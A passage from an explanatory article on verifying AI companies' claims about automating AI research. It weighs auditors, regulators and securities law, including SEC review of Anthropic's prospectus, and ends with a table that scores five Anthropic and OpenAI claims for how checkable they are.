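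Auditors could check narrower claims, such as whether Anthropic calculated its 26% by the method it described, or whether OpenAI dropped awkward cases from its success rates. But auditors need a standard to audit against, and none exists for the automation of research. If the company chose and paid them, they would also have a reason not to challenge it.

Unlike evaluators and auditors, a regulator could demand the same figures from every company and publish a comparison while keeping the details secret. This would largely prevent the disclosures from helping rivals. The regulator would need legal powers and staff who understood the research, but ETV Bharat notes that the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves.

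Securities law already applies to Anthropic's prospectus. Before a company lists, staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) may ask it for evidence to support its business claims, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1*. Anthropic submitted its first confidential draft on 1 June and amended it five times before the public filing of 26 October. Outsiders can compare the drafts to guess what the SEC questioned, although a company may revise a draft for its own reasons.

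American investors can sue over materially false statements in a prospectus, which gives a company a strong reason to be accurate about the past and present. The law is much less effective against forecasts, especially undated ones that come with pages of warnings. It also protects investors, who may not care whether a person or a machine thought of a method as long as it makes money. Embedded evaluators who keep a log look like the best way available now to find out where ideas come from, though a regulator with access to several companies' logs would be better.

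A quicker way to check any announcement about RSI is to look for a definition, a date, a result that would count as failure, and someone outside the company who can confirm the claim. The table gives a claim one point for each of these it has and half a point for each it partly has. A high score means the claim is easy to check, but it could still be false.

| Claim | Definition | Date | Failure condition | Outside check | Score |
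|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has crossed its twofold threshold | Yes: two years of progress in one | Yes: its latest filing | Yes: a rate below two | Partly: METR, with most of the key evidence redacted | 3.5 |
| Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D | Yes: level AL4 | Yes: August 2026 | Partly: other raters could reach a lower figure | No: Anthropic's own models did the rating | 2.5 |
| OpenAI has built a research intern | Partly: no success rate for tasks lasting days | Yes: September 2026 | No | No | 1.5 |
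| OpenAI will build an automated AI researcher | No: no task length or level of supervision | Yes: March 2028 | No | No | 1 |
| Claude will discover compute multipliers entirely by itself | Partly: no minimum size or number | No | No | No | 0.5 |
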